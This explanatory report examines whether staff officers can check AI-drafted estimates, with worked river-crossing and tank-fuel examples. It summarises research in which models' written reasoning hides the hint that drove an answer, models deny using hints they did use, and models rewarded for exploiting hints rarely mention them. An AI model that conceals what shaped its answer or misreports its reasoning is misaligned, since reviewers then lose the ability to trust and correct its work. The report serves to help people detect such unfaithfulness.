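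Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. People relied less on these wrong answers than on wrong answers with consistent explanations, and less than when they saw no explanation. This fits the idea that explanations help when they make errors easy to find, because a reader can see from the paragraph alone that 213 is only about half of 430.

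The evidence on contradictions is weaker than the evidence on sources. The researchers found the contradictions in text ChatGPT wrote in the summer of 2024 rather than planting them, so the result rests on three questions that may have differed in other ways. Newer models may also contradict themselves less often, in which case readers would lose this warning even when the answer was wrong.

### Written reasons for rejecting a proposal

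Exam problems and trivia have correct answers, but much of a staff's work is closer to screening proposals, where reviewers judge whether an idea is good enough to take further. Several news reports in 2026 claimed that an AI's written reasons had led evaluators to reject good proposals. The reports were based on a field experiment by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*.

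The researchers worked with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. 228 evaluators screened 48 real entries to a global health competition, making 3,002 decisions. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 of the evaluators were experts and the rest came from a wider community of screeners. Some evaluators worked without AI, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject each entry, and some saw the recommendation with written reasons.

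Evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendation than those without, especially when it recommended rejection. They agreed most often when its reasons were persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria. In the 2025 version of the paper, both groups with AI made better decisions than the group without it, but evaluators who saw written reasons did no better than those who saw only the recommendation. Lane and colleagues also saw signs that the reasons led evaluators to reject more unconventional entries with high potential.

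A later version, as quoted by Wright (2026) in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, found that recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with reasons did not. The reasons made evaluators more willing to follow the AI in rejecting entries, including entries that an expert panel wanted to advance, and less likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong. The two versions disagree about whether advice with reasons is better than no advice, but in both, adding reasons to the advice did not improve decisions.

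*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), an early draft, interpreted the same experiment more favourably. It reported that evaluators who engaged more deeply with the AI's reasons for failing an entry on objective criteria overruled it more often. Written reasons may therefore help people who examine them and mislead those who skim, although people who were already suspicious may have read more closely.

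In this study, an entry counts as "good" if the expert panel wanted it to advance. Nobody yet knows which projects will succeed, so some of the evaluators' supposed errors may have been reasonable disagreements with the panel. Anyone trying to measure whether a staff had rated a risk correctly would face the same problem.

A wrongly rejected proposal is also hard to discover later. If a staff drops a workable course of action because a model's rationale makes the supply risk sound prohibitive, the plan is never carried out, so no one sees that the supplies would have been sufficient or has an obvious reason to reopen the estimate. A review that looks only for excessive optimism would miss this error.

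Other recent experiments also found that written explanations changed people's reliance on the AI or their confidence more than their accuracy. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that such explanations somewhat increased reliance on the AI's predictions without substantially changing accuracy, however persuasive the researchers made them. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) also reports no detectable gain in accuracy, but found that explanations shifted people's confidence regardless of content.

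### Confidence, and explaining the doubt instead

An explanation can make people more confident in a wrong answer even if they would have accepted it anyway. When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, an explanation raised people's average confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.47 on a seven-point scale, while the share who answered correctly fell from 21.8% to 17.2%. They wanted to ask Theta a follow-up question in 27.6% of cases, down from 65.3% without an explanation. For a staff, the drop in follow-up questions could be the more serious effect, because officers often find out that a truck is missing by asking one.

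Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. According to Palod and colleagues, the study found that people overestimated the model's accuracy when they read its default explanations.

One response is to have the model explain why it is unsure instead of defending its verdict. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Copenhagen, includes work of this kind on automated fact-checking, where a model compares a claim with written evidence. In an enemy estimate, the model would identify the two reports that conflict and explain what each would imply, instead of arguing that an attack is likely. The officer would then know which reports to look at first.

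Sun distinguishes between whether people find an explanation understandable and whether it helps them do their task. An explanation of a model's uncertainty also has to help the officer who is checking the estimate. It might direct the officer to the right report, or it might make the estimate look so candid that the officer stops checking. It also covers only the uncertainty that the model can detect. Without the maintenance record, for example, the model has no basis for flagging the fourth truck.

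### How far these reviewers resemble a staff officer

Palod and colleagues' participants most resemble an officer who must approve an estimate outside their own field, or one who cannot open the reports behind it. A logistics officer who can call a nearby maintenance section is much better placed to check the estimate. The links in Kim and colleagues' experiment come closer to that situation. Lane and colleagues' evaluators most closely match officers comparing courses of action, since they included experts and judged real proposals against several criteria.

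In both question-answering experiments, the AI was wrong half the time. Staffs would probably stop using a model that unreliable, and a more accurate one would change the figures. If only 5 answers in 100 were wrong, and people shown one-sided arguments accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, false trust would drop from 43.9% to about 4%. They would still accept 58% of the errors, and perhaps more in practice, because a reviewer who rarely finds a mistake has less reason to keep looking.

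The online participants were paid volunteers who risked 25 cents or nothing on each answer. An officer has far more at stake, but that does not guarantee careful checking. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, mention lawyers who filed a court brief citing six cases that a language model had made up. They also warn that skilled professionals may accept plausible errors when they lack the time to examine them, and time is often short in a headquarters.

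DHInsights (2026) describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which primary care physicians and lay people judged images of skin lesions with different kinds of AI help, including explanations written by a language model. The explanations did not significantly raise accuracy, but the physicians' confidence was a better guide to whether they were right than the lay people's was. If the same holds for staff officers, an experienced reviewer's doubts about an estimate would deserve more attention than a volunteer's.

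None of these experiments tested reviewers working as a staff. In a headquarters, the operations officer may notice that the march in the fuel estimate is two hours shorter than the one in the movement plan. Colleagues can also make review less reliable, for example if each section assumes another has checked the figure, or if a junior officer is reluctant to question a rationale the chief of staff has praised.

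## Why a sound-looking rationale may not show how the model reached its figure

A language model can take a figure from elsewhere in the request and then write a plausible argument for it, and every sentence of that argument may be true. An officer who reads the argument may mistake it for an account of how the model reached the figure. Researchers call a rationale faithful if it describes what produced the model's answer. Whether faithfulness matters to a reviewer depends on how much of the estimate they can check themselves.

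### Three faults in one river-crossing estimate

Suppose a battalion has to cross a river tonight on rafts, and a model drafts the following estimate. The figures are again fictitious.

> Forty-eight vehicles must cross. Two rafts are available, and each carries two vehicles. The river is 120 metres wide and the current is slow, so a round trip will take 15 minutes. The rafts can therefore move 16 vehicles an hour, and the crossing will take three hours.

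The draft might get a fact wrong. For example, if the vehicle list left out an attached company with 16 vehicles, 64 vehicles would have to cross, and the rafts would need four hours. A reviewer can find this error by comparing the list with the units that are due to cross.

The facts might also be true but fail to support the conclusion. Width and current affect how long a raft spends on the water, but a round trip also includes driving vehicles on and off, which takes longer in the dark. If a round trip takes 20 minutes instead of 15, the rafts move 12 vehicles an hour and the crossing again takes four hours. A careful reader can spot this gap in the text by asking what the 15 minutes cover.

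Or the rationale might not have produced the figure. Suppose the officer's request mentioned that the brigade plan allows three hours for the crossing. The model chose three hours because of that line, and wrote "15 minutes" in the rationale to match. Without the line, it would have written 20 minutes and four hours. The draft doesn't mention the brigade plan, so a reviewer who sees only the draft can't tell where the figure came from.

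The three-hour figure may still be right, since the engineers who helped write the plan may have timed the rafts. But the staff wanted the estimate so they could check whether the plan was realistic, and they cannot do that with a figure copied from the plan. In a briefing, the copied figure would look like independent confirmation.

These faults can occur together. The argument doesn't justify the 15 minutes, so the model could adjust that figure to make its answer fit the plan. It could not adjust the numbers of vehicles and rafts in this way.

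### Planting a hint

Nobody can see from the text alone what produced a model's answer. Researchers therefore plant a hint and look for it in the model's written reasoning. They ask a question once as it stands and once with a hint, for example that a Stanford professor favours answer A. If the model switches to A, they attribute the switch to the hint. The usual score is

acknowledgement rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all switched answers.

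Turpin and colleagues made the approach well known with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), in which they gave models worked examples that favoured a particular answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the models' answers followed the bias, while their reasoning gave a different explanation.

In 2025 Anthropic ran such tests on reasoning models, which are trained to write long reasoning traces. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the answers the hint had influenced, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Anthropic also studied models that had been rewarded in training for exploiting hints, and these relied on the hints more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

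Young repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions. Written hints changed 10,276 answers, and the traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size did not predict it. In about a tenth of all runs with a written hint, the hint changed the answer and the trace did not acknowledge it.

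Young scored the traces in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the second, a keyword search passed any trace that mentioned the hint in recognisable words, and three other models judged the rest.

| Planted hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgement | Acknowledged, by keywords and three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
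| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key attached to the question | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer obtained by unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Staff requests can easily contain hints like those in the first two rows. An officer might paste in last week's running estimate, or mention that the chief of staff expects three hours. Claude judged that models acknowledged these hints least. The professor's opinion scores far higher by the other method, presumably because models named the professor in many traces without presenting the opinion as a reason for the answer.

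Rates from different studies are hard to compare because they depend so much on the judge. Young's acknowledgement rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, nearly twice Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model, so the higher rate is not evidence that models have become more faithful.

These rates describe reasoning traces, but an officer may see only the final answer and its rationale. Young's keyword searches found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. Hints appeared in 93% of traces from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and in none of its answers. The questions were multiple choice, with four options, so some answers may have left out the hint because they left out most of the reasoning. Even so, an officer who can open the trace should look there for any mention of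 the brigade plan.

Newer models do not necessarily write more informative reasoning traces. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

The hint test has weaknesses. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to reconsider a question and find a sound argument that settles it. A model may also switch to the hinted answer by luck, since a model that failed a multiple-choice question may pick the right option on its second attempt. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions that the model has already answered correctly and hinting at wrong answers, which the model is unlikely to reach by chance.

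Unfaithful reasoning also occurs when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for it in ordinary test questions. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, with different reasoning each time. For example, a model might answer yes when one officer asks whether the crossing will finish by 0300, and yes when another asks whether it will run past 0300.

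### Cutting or altering the reasoning

Researchers can also alter the reasoning itself. If they cut off the crossing rationale after its second sentence and the model still answers three hours, the sentence about the width and current was probably not needed to produce the figure.

Lanham and colleagues tried this on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They also inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning and let it continue from there. In one problem, the model's answer clearly depended on its written reasoning. The problem stated that 30% of people own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had correctly multiplied the two to get 7.2%. After the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, it calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

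The reasoning hardly mattered on three sets of school science questions, where it changed the model's answer less than 10% of the time. On algebra problems, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time. The model scored 96% on the easiest science set with or without reasoning, while reasoning raised its algebra score from 28% to 43%. A model with 175 billion parameters also relied on its reasoning less than one with 13 billion, changing its answer after reasoning less often on seven of the eight question sets.

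Those models are now old, but Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, found something similar with a finer method. They restarted a model's reasoning 50 times from each step and counted how often it reached the same final answer. Two steps in one geometry solution looked almost alike because both raised the possibility of a mistake. One made no difference, while the other uncovered a sign error and raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%. The researchers then asked language models to pick out the important steps from the text, and the best model achieved about a ninth of the maximum score that the noise in the data allowed. People might do better, but the experiment did not test them.

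Du and colleagues also gave a small model 100 accounts of personal disputes in which most readers thought the writer was in the wrong, with and without a suggestion that the writer was not. The share of responses containing at least one step that changed the chance of the final answer by more than ten percentage points fell from 58% without the suggestion to 15% with it. With the suggestion, the model still wrote out its reasons, but its answer was usually settled before it began writing them.

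These tests can show that the reasoning affected the answer, but they can't rule out other influences. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) points out that a model may process several routes to an answer at once and write down only one. The model in the crossing example might really have calculated from the rafts, while the brigade plan also influenced its guess for the round trip, moving it towards 15 minutes.

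### When the source of a figure matters

If a reviewer can check a derivation from start to finish, it doesn't matter what produced it. Suppose the engineers have timed a round trip in the dark, including loading, at 15 minutes, and the reviewer has confirmed the numbers of vehicles and rafts. The three-hour figure then follows, even if the model copied it from the plan. Fok and Weld had this kind of case in mind when they argued that, for a single decision, faithfulness matters much less than verification.

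But the derivation has to be complete. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) calls this property coverage, meaning that the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to produce the same output. The crossing rationale lacks coverage because a person would also need to know how long loading takes to get from a 120-metre river with a slow current to a 15-minute round trip.

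Faithfulness matters when the reviewer checks part of a rationale and infers the rest. A reviewer might confirm the 48 vehicles, the two rafts and their capacity, the width of the river and the speed of the current. If they find no mistakes, they might conclude that the 15 minutes is probably sound too. That inference is fair if the model worked forward from those facts. But if it worked backward from the brigade plan, the confirmed facts are no evidence for the 15 minutes, which is the one figure in doubt.

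Faithfulness also matters when a staff reuses the model's work. If the crossing moves to a point where the river is 300 metres wide, an officer who believed the rationale would expect a new draft to give a longer round trip. A model that fits its figures to the plan might give three hours again. If it did the same at every later crossing, the staff would get no warning when the plan was too optimistic.

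### Reasoning that a problem requires

Much of the evidence against written reasoning comes from tests with hints that a model can use without working anything out. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, argues that written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), it gave three models mathematics problems they could not solve, along with hints to the answers. Some hints stated the answer outright, while others required work, such as counting the characters in a line of Latin and adding 4,002. When a hint was too complicated to use without written reasoning, METR found only three runs out of 21,272 in which the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the hint.

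This standard is looser than Anthropic's. A trace could pass by working through the clue's calculation even if it gave a false source for the numbers, such as a dream. By the stricter standard, the traces were unreliable even on complicated clues. But METR had another model read the traces and judge whether each run had used a clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs that had and wrongly flagged about 4% of those that had not. It worked nearly as well on the simplest clues, so an unfaithful trace can still contain enough information to show that a clue was used.

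Other results support the argument. The model Lanham and colleagues tested depended most on its reasoning in algebra, where it did worst when answering without reasoning. Du and colleagues found a step that mattered in almost all solutions to hard competition problems, but less often in solutions to easier ones. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes a related distinction between reasoning that carries out a computation and reasoning that rationalises an answer.

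METR's finding is more reassuring to a staff about a long fuel calculation than about the river crossing. If the request allows three hours for the crossing, the model already has the answer and can use it without writing out any reasoning. METR's prompts also pushed the models to use the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often than usual. Finally, METR studied reasoning traces, whereas a rationale written after the answer may have played no part in producing it.

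### Two tests a reviewer can run

Asking the model whether the brigade plan influenced its figure is not a dependable test. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes models that denied seeing any hint in a question when they had demonstrably used one. A reviewer with access to the model can instead alter the request and see whether the figure changes.

A reviewer can test the rationale by changing an input that should matter, after first working out how the figure should respond. Raising the number of vehicles from 48 to 96, for example, should make the crossing take six hours, but this tests only the arithmetic, which the reviewer could check by hand. Changing the facts that supposedly support the doubtful figure is more revealing. If the reviewer changes the river's width to 300 metres and the model still gives a round trip of 15 minutes, the width probably did not produce the original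 figure.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues automated this kind of test and ran it on thousands of model behaviours (*Would this change your answer?*, 2026). In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts to explain some computer code. The function's two inputs were named "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", which does not affect what the code does, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts. The model had evidently relied on the names without following the arithmetic.

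The researchers ran each version 30 times because a model can give different answers to the same request. An officer won't usually have time for that. A single rerun proves little, but five runs of each version should be enough to reveal a large effect. Each version should change only one thing, and each run should start in a new conversation because the model's earlier answer may influence the next one.

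The new rationale is also worth reading. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the example of someone who stays late to finish a colleague's report. If adding the word "secretly" changes the model's judgement of the act, a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy. Likewise, if a wider river lengthens the model's estimate for the crossing, the new rationale should give the width as a reason.

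The other test is to ask again with the suggested answer removed. The reviewer deletes the line about the plan's three hours, along with any earlier estimate or comment that reveals the expected time, and changes nothing else. Suppose five runs with the line all give three hours, and five without it give between three and a half and four and a half hours. The plan's time then probably determined the model's figure, even though every fact in the rationale was true. The reviewer can confirm this by substituting a different time, say five hours, and checking whether the estimate moves toward it.

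Neither test shows which figure is right. If the plan's three hours came from engineers who had timed the rafts, deleting that line removes good information. A figure that doesn't change may also be correct, because a slightly wider river adds little time if loading takes 12 of the 15 minutes. And the model would pass both tests if its only mistake were leaving out the attached company. A failed test gives the reviewer a number to check outside the draft, in this case by asking the engineers to time a loaded raft in the dark.

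## Checking a logistics estimate

A reviewer has more data for checking a supply estimate than for checking the river crossing. Published tables list how much fuel vehicles burn, stock reports show what a unit holds, and the unit's records show what it used last time.

The checks are easiest to do in the order the figures depend on one another. An officer first confirms the force list, which shows the vehicles and people the estimate has to cover. Next, the officer checks the planning factors and the edition they come from, and the activity profile, which sets out how long each vehicle will drive or idle and over what ground. The officer can then redo the arithmetic, compare the result with the stock on hand and the trucks available to carry it, and finally compare it with recorded consumption.

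Suppose a model drafts this estimate for a tank battalion's attack. The battalion is fictitious, but the fuel rate is real.

> The battalion has 58 tanks ready, and the plan gives them six hours of cross-country movement. The published rate for this movement is 56.6 gallons an hour per tank, so the tanks need 19,697 gallons. A fuel truck carries 2,250 gallons. Nine loads are therefore enough, and the support company has nine trucks.

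The draft leaves out ten hours in which the tanks will stand with their engines running. An M1, the US Army's main battle tank, burns 17.3 gallons an hour at idle. The full calculation is:

- cross-country: 58 × 56.6 × 6 = 19,697 gallons
- idling: 58 × 17.3 × 10 = 10,034 gallons
- total: 29,731 gallons, or 14 loads

Both rates come from the U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020). A battalion that relied on the draft would be short five loads of fuel, about a third of what its tanks need.

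### Where planning factors come from

Some planning factors are rates for one machine, like the two above. Others cover a whole unit for a day, such as the 117,708 gallons the same guide gives for an armoured brigade. A daily total is quicker to use, but it relies on someone else's assumptions about driving and idling.

The Army's planning factors come from the Planning Data Branch, an office of its Combined Arms Support Command. *Operational Logistics Planner for a Leaner, More Capable Expeditionary Army* (Reith, Van Drew and Hines, 2016) explains that the branch starts mostly from records of supply transactions in current operations. For fuel, it also needs a usage profile for each type of equipment, covering idle hours, daily travel and the share of that travel on roads and open ground. If the branch has no data on a new item, it borrows figures from a similar one. Its analysts also use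 common sense, for example by questioning a record that lists a pair of boots at 50 pounds. The Army's logistics staff approves the results every year. The Army regulation *Logistics Planning Factors and Data Management* (2021) now governs this work.

Most planners get these factors from OPLOG Planner, a program that the branch updates every year. The U.S. Army's *How Data Analytics Will Improve Logistics Planning* describes it as the most widely used logistics planning tool in operational units.

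A language model may take its rates from an older source. Extracts from the U.S. Army's *Staff Officers' Field Manual* (1987) are still online, although the Army declared the manual obsolete in 1994. Reith and colleagues note that the Army also stopped approving its data for planning. Older Army training material gives the M1 the same 56.6 gallons an hour cross-country but only 10.8 at idle. With that idle rate, the battalion's requirement falls to 25,961 gallons, or 12 loads. Other public figures for the M1 range from 10 gallons an hour at basic idle to more than 30 at "tactical" idle. If a rationale cites only "Army planning data", the reviewer can't tell which rate the model used, so the draft should name the edition.

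Even a current factor is an average, so actual use will differ from it. Johnson and Coryell (2016), in *Logistics forecasting and estimates in the brigade combat team*, point out that an attack through temperate forest consumes supplies at very different rates from one in a desert. A NATO method described in the Army course text *Part A Historical Data Method* adjusts for this by multiplying the basic fuel total by separate factors for combat, terrain and climate. These factors cannot predict specific delays, such as a column waiting three hours at a damaged bridge.

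### From the force list to the fuel trucks

The force list should show the equipment that will actually be present. The U.S. Army's *Brigade Combat Teams* (2010) warns that a unit's authorised equipment can differ from the standard design for its type. Some of the authorised vehicles may also be in the workshop. The Army's Quick Logistics Estimation Tool, a spreadsheet, assumes that every authorised vehicle is present, working and in use, according to *The Trouble with LOGSTATs* (Barron, 2025). If six of the 58 tanks were under repair, the requirement would drop to 26,655 gallons.

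A force list can also leave out equipment that uses fuel. StrategyPage's *Armor* (2001) reports that US armoured divisions used 565,000 gallons a day in the 1991 Gulf War, and that M1s accounted for 40% of that. The estimate above covers only tanks, so the battalion as a whole would need more than 29,731 gallons.

To check the planning factor, a reviewer finds the vehicle in the current table and reads the right column. In this case the rate is correct. The idle rate is in the next column, which might prompt an alert reviewer to ask about idling, but the check doesn't require it.

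The draft's error is in the activity profile, and the quickest test is whether the hours add up to a day. In an example by Johnson and Coryell, 14 Bradley fighting vehicles idle for 16 hours and drive over rugged ground for eight, for a total of 24. The draft for the tank battalion accounts for only six hours. An officer who asks about the other 18 learns that the tanks will idle for ten and have their engines off for eight. The formula for tracked combat vehicles in the Army course text *Bulk Petroleum Computation Methods* has separate lines for idling, cross-country movement and secondary roads, so a reviewer who used that layout would find the idling line blank.

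An officer used to Bradleys might not ask about idling, because a Bradley burns only 1.4 gallons an hour at idle, and idling accounts for only about 13% of the fuel in Johnson and Coryell's example. But an idling M1 burns almost as much fuel an hour as a Bradley driving cross-country.

Redoing the arithmetic takes a minute with a calculator. The reviewer then has to decide how much of the total the trucks must deliver, because the tanks already have fuel in them. Barron notes that a combined arms battalion, which mixes tanks and infantry vehicles, has more than 24,000 gallons in its vehicles just after refuelling. The trucks can bring less than the tanks burn if the tanks may finish the day nearly empty, but they have to replace all of it if the commander wants the tanks ready to fight again the next morning. The draft should state which it assumes. Barron also recommends that a support company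 report the fuel for its own vehicles separately from the fuel it carries for others, so that nobody counts the company's own supply as available for issue. All of these checks assume that the stock report is recent.

Transport capacity also depends on planning factors. The fuel truck in the example holds 2,500 gallons. Johnson and Coryell advise against filling fuel storage completely, because fuel expands, and the example leaves a tenth of the truck empty, for a load of 2,250 gallons. But the U.S. Army's guide lists the 2,500 gallons as usable capacity, which may already allow for expansion. At 2,500 gallons per load, the battalion would need 12 loads instead of 14, so the reviewer should find out which figure the unit uses.

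The number of trips matters as much as the number of loads. Nine trucks can carry the draft's nine loads at once, but with 14 loads, five trucks must make a second trip. If the fuel point is 40 kilometres away and the convoy averages 20 kilometres an hour, the second trip adds four hours of driving, plus time for loading and pumping. Johnson and Coryell also recommend resting a third of the vehicles and crews at any time. That would leave six trucks on the road, and the 14 loads would take three trips.

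### Comparing the result with recorded consumption

The U.S. Army's guide refers planners to OPLOG Planner and to the unit's own records for more up-to-date fuel factors. Records reflect details that a table leaves out, such as how long this battalion's crews leave their engines running. They are most useful when converted to fuel per vehicle. Suppose 55 of the battalion's tanks burned 27,000 gallons on a similar day last week, or about 491 gallons each. The draft allows 340 gallons per tank, while the full calculation allows 513. The draft's lower figure gives the officer a reason to ask what has changed since last week, though it doesn't prove the draft wrong.

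Johnson and Coryell warn against relying mainly on past consumption to estimate a new operation's needs, because the records are useful only once the operation has settled into a pattern. Barron recommends that staffs compare each forecast with the unit's actual use over the previous 24 hours and change the planning factors if the forecasts are repeatedly wrong. These recommendations are compatible, because records from a week of defence are little help in estimating fuel for the first day of an attack, but by the third day the staff has two days of relevant figures.

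Checking a fuel estimate requires records of fuel burned, but many records show fuel issued instead. If the tanks filled up late on Monday and again early on Wednesday, Tuesday's record could show almost no consumption. A battalion's vehicles hold more than 24,000 gallons, so the timing of refuelling can shift nearly a day's supply from one report to another.

The table shows how each check would fare against the draft that leaves out idling.

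| Check | Does it expose the omission? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Force list | No | The battalion does have 58 tanks |
| Planning factor and edition | No | 56.6 is the published cross-country rate |
| Activity profile | Yes | The draft accounts for 6 hours of 24 |
| Arithmetic | No | The multiplication is correct |
| Stock on hand | No, if the unit holds at least 19,697 gallons | The draft asks for no more than that |
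| Transport capacity | No | Nine trucks can carry nine loads |
| Published daily total for a battalion | No | The table gives 20,673 gallons |
| The unit's own records | Probably | Its tanks used far more on a similar day |

A hurried reviewer who checks the draft against the published daily total might accept the wrong estimate and question the right one. The draft's figure is within 5% of the published total, and the correct figure is 44% higher. The match is a coincidence, because the published total is for a combined arms battalion with more tanks than infantry vehicles, and the battalion in the draft has different vehicles. The U.S. Army's guide offers its daily totals only as a starting point for planning.

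A careful reader of the rationale would also find nothing wrong, because every figure in it is correct for the movement it describes. The reviewer has to notice that something is missing, which is much easier when a standard layout requires an entry for every hour of the day.

### Arithmetic and unit errors

Language models sometimes get numbers wrong in ways that a reader can catch, as ChatGPT did with Brazil's share of South America's population in Kim and colleagues' study. Labels can also mislead them, as the names "max" and "min" misled Gemma in experiments by Karvonen and colleagues. A model could similarly mistake the M1's idle fuel rate for the tank's average over the whole day, because some older Army material labels the idle rate "Idle/Avg".

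Neither study was designed to count arithmetic errors, and no study found so far gives an error rate for 2026 models on fuel or supply calculations. Newer models may well calculate more reliably than the models in these two studies. The reviewer should still redo any multiplication not done by a spreadsheet or other tool, because the check takes little time.

Reviewers need to check units separately, because repeating the calculation with the same wrong rate gives the same wrong result. The U.S. Army's guide lists the AH-64E attack helicopter's fuel consumption as 1,072 pounds an hour and, in the next column, a planning rate of 175 gallons an hour. Eight helicopters flying for two hours need 2,800 gallons. Misreading the pounds figure as gallons would give 17,152.

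An error that large would probably stand out when someone tried to find the trucks, but smaller ones are harder to notice. The Army measures ammunition in short tons of 2,000 pounds, each about 0.907 metric tons, so a draft that confused the two would be off by roughly a tenth and still look reasonable. A reviewer can find either error by writing the unit beside every number and checking that the units cancel. For example, vehicles × gallons per vehicle per hour × hours leaves gallons.

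### The GIDE 9 trial

In March 2024 the Pentagon tested generative AI on logistics planning as part of GIDE 9, the ninth Global Information Dominance Experiment. Supply officers from several combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations around the world, worked on problems such as moving supplies and support units. Breaking Defense reports that one team used the AI and another followed the usual process, and that the assessors did not know which team had produced the work. Federal News Network (2024) also describes the comparison and quotes the experiment's director, Colonel Matthew Strohmeyer, who stressed that the participants were "actual warfighters" and not research organisations.

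The officers thought the AI had great potential to sort through masses of detail and outline options for a commander. Strohmeyer said it had proved valuable for certain uses, and he called its output "initial content creation, not the final answer." He was especially positive about narrow requests, such as finding recent changes in an area's road network, where the system could show its sources for officers to check.

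Blind assessment was a sound choice, because assessors who knew which plans came from the AI might have judged them differently. But neither news report gives scores or error counts for the plans. The experiment also introduced new ways for commands to share live data, and the reports don't make clear whether both teams had them. If only the AI team did, better data could explain some of what the officers liked. Strohmeyer's team was still going through the feedback when he spoke.

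The trial therefore supports only the claim that supply officers found the drafts useful in 2024. It doesn't show whether they could identify bad drafts. A future trial could test that with the same design by planting errors in some drafts, such as a missing line for idling, and counting how many the officers caught.

The Pentagon's interest later moved towards more specialised systems. The Defense Logistics Agency had companies demonstrate AI for particular logistics problems in 45-minute sessions that included a live simulation. Captain Xavier Lugo, who had led the Pentagon's generative AI task force at the time of GIDE 9, said there that the work was "no longer about chatbots or foundational models". A Defense Logistics Agency graphic from March 2025 lists more than 55 AI models in production, testing or use for areas such as demand planning. General chatbots returned in December 2025,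 when GenAI.mil opened. Staff officers can now ask one for a fuel estimate without any of the shared data that the Pentagon had tried to provide in GIDE 9.

### Where checking is cheap and where it is not

Recomputing a fuel estimate takes much less work than producing one. Someone who has the force list, the rates and the hours can redo the example in a few minutes. Most of the work in producing the estimate is working out the hours, because a planner has to decide where the battalion will go, how fast, and how long it will wait. The reviewer can look up the hours if the model copied them from an approved movement plan, but has to redo much of the planner's work if the model generated them without a source.

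The hours also affect the answer more than small differences in the rates do, as these variations on the example show.

| Version of the estimate | Gallons | Loads |
|---|---|---|
| Full calculation | 29,731 | 14 |
| Rates rounded to 57 and 17 gallons an hour | 29,696 | 14 |
| Older idle rate of 10.8 gallons an hour | 25,961 | 12 |
| Six hours on roads instead of cross-country | 25,555 | 12 |
| Eight hours cross-country and eight idling | 34,290 | 16 |
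| Idling left out | 19,697 | 9 |

Rounding the rates changes the total by 35 gallons, which is less fuel than one tank burns in an hour of cross-country driving. Replacing two hours of idling with cross-country driving adds two loads. A reviewer with ten minutes should therefore check that the rates are roughly right and come from the current edition, then spend most of the time asking the operations section about the hours.

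Adding a safety margin is a poor substitute for this work. A 10% margin would raise the flawed draft's figure to 21,667 gallons, still more than 8,000 short, and making up for the missing idle time would take a 51% margin. Large margins also create extra work. Barron describes a brigade whose battalions each request 5,000 gallons that they have no room for. The division then sends four tanker trucks and eight soldiers on an unnecessary journey, and the drivers lose rest.

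Combat makes the activity profile even harder to check, because the hours of movement in an attack depend partly on how the enemy responds, while a march follows a known route. To study how energy affects a force's fighting power, RAND (2015) developed a new method of linking fuel consumption models to combat simulations. A battalion staff has no time for such a project, so its estimate will rest on someone's opinion of how the fight will go. A reviewer can do little more than compare that opinion with another experienced officer's.

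Loss rates have the same problem. If enemy attacks stop a tenth of the fuel trucks from arriving, the battalion must send 15 loads to receive 29,731 gallons on average, and if they stop a quarter, it must send 18. The reviewer can work out either figure in a minute, but choosing between a tenth and a quarter requires a judgement about the enemy's drones, artillery and intentions that no table of planning factors contains. Losses may also be uneven. An enemy that understands how much fuel tanks need may wait for the convoy and destroy most of it at once, and an average loss rate would then be a poor guide to whether the tanks can keep moving.

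## Checking a terrain estimate

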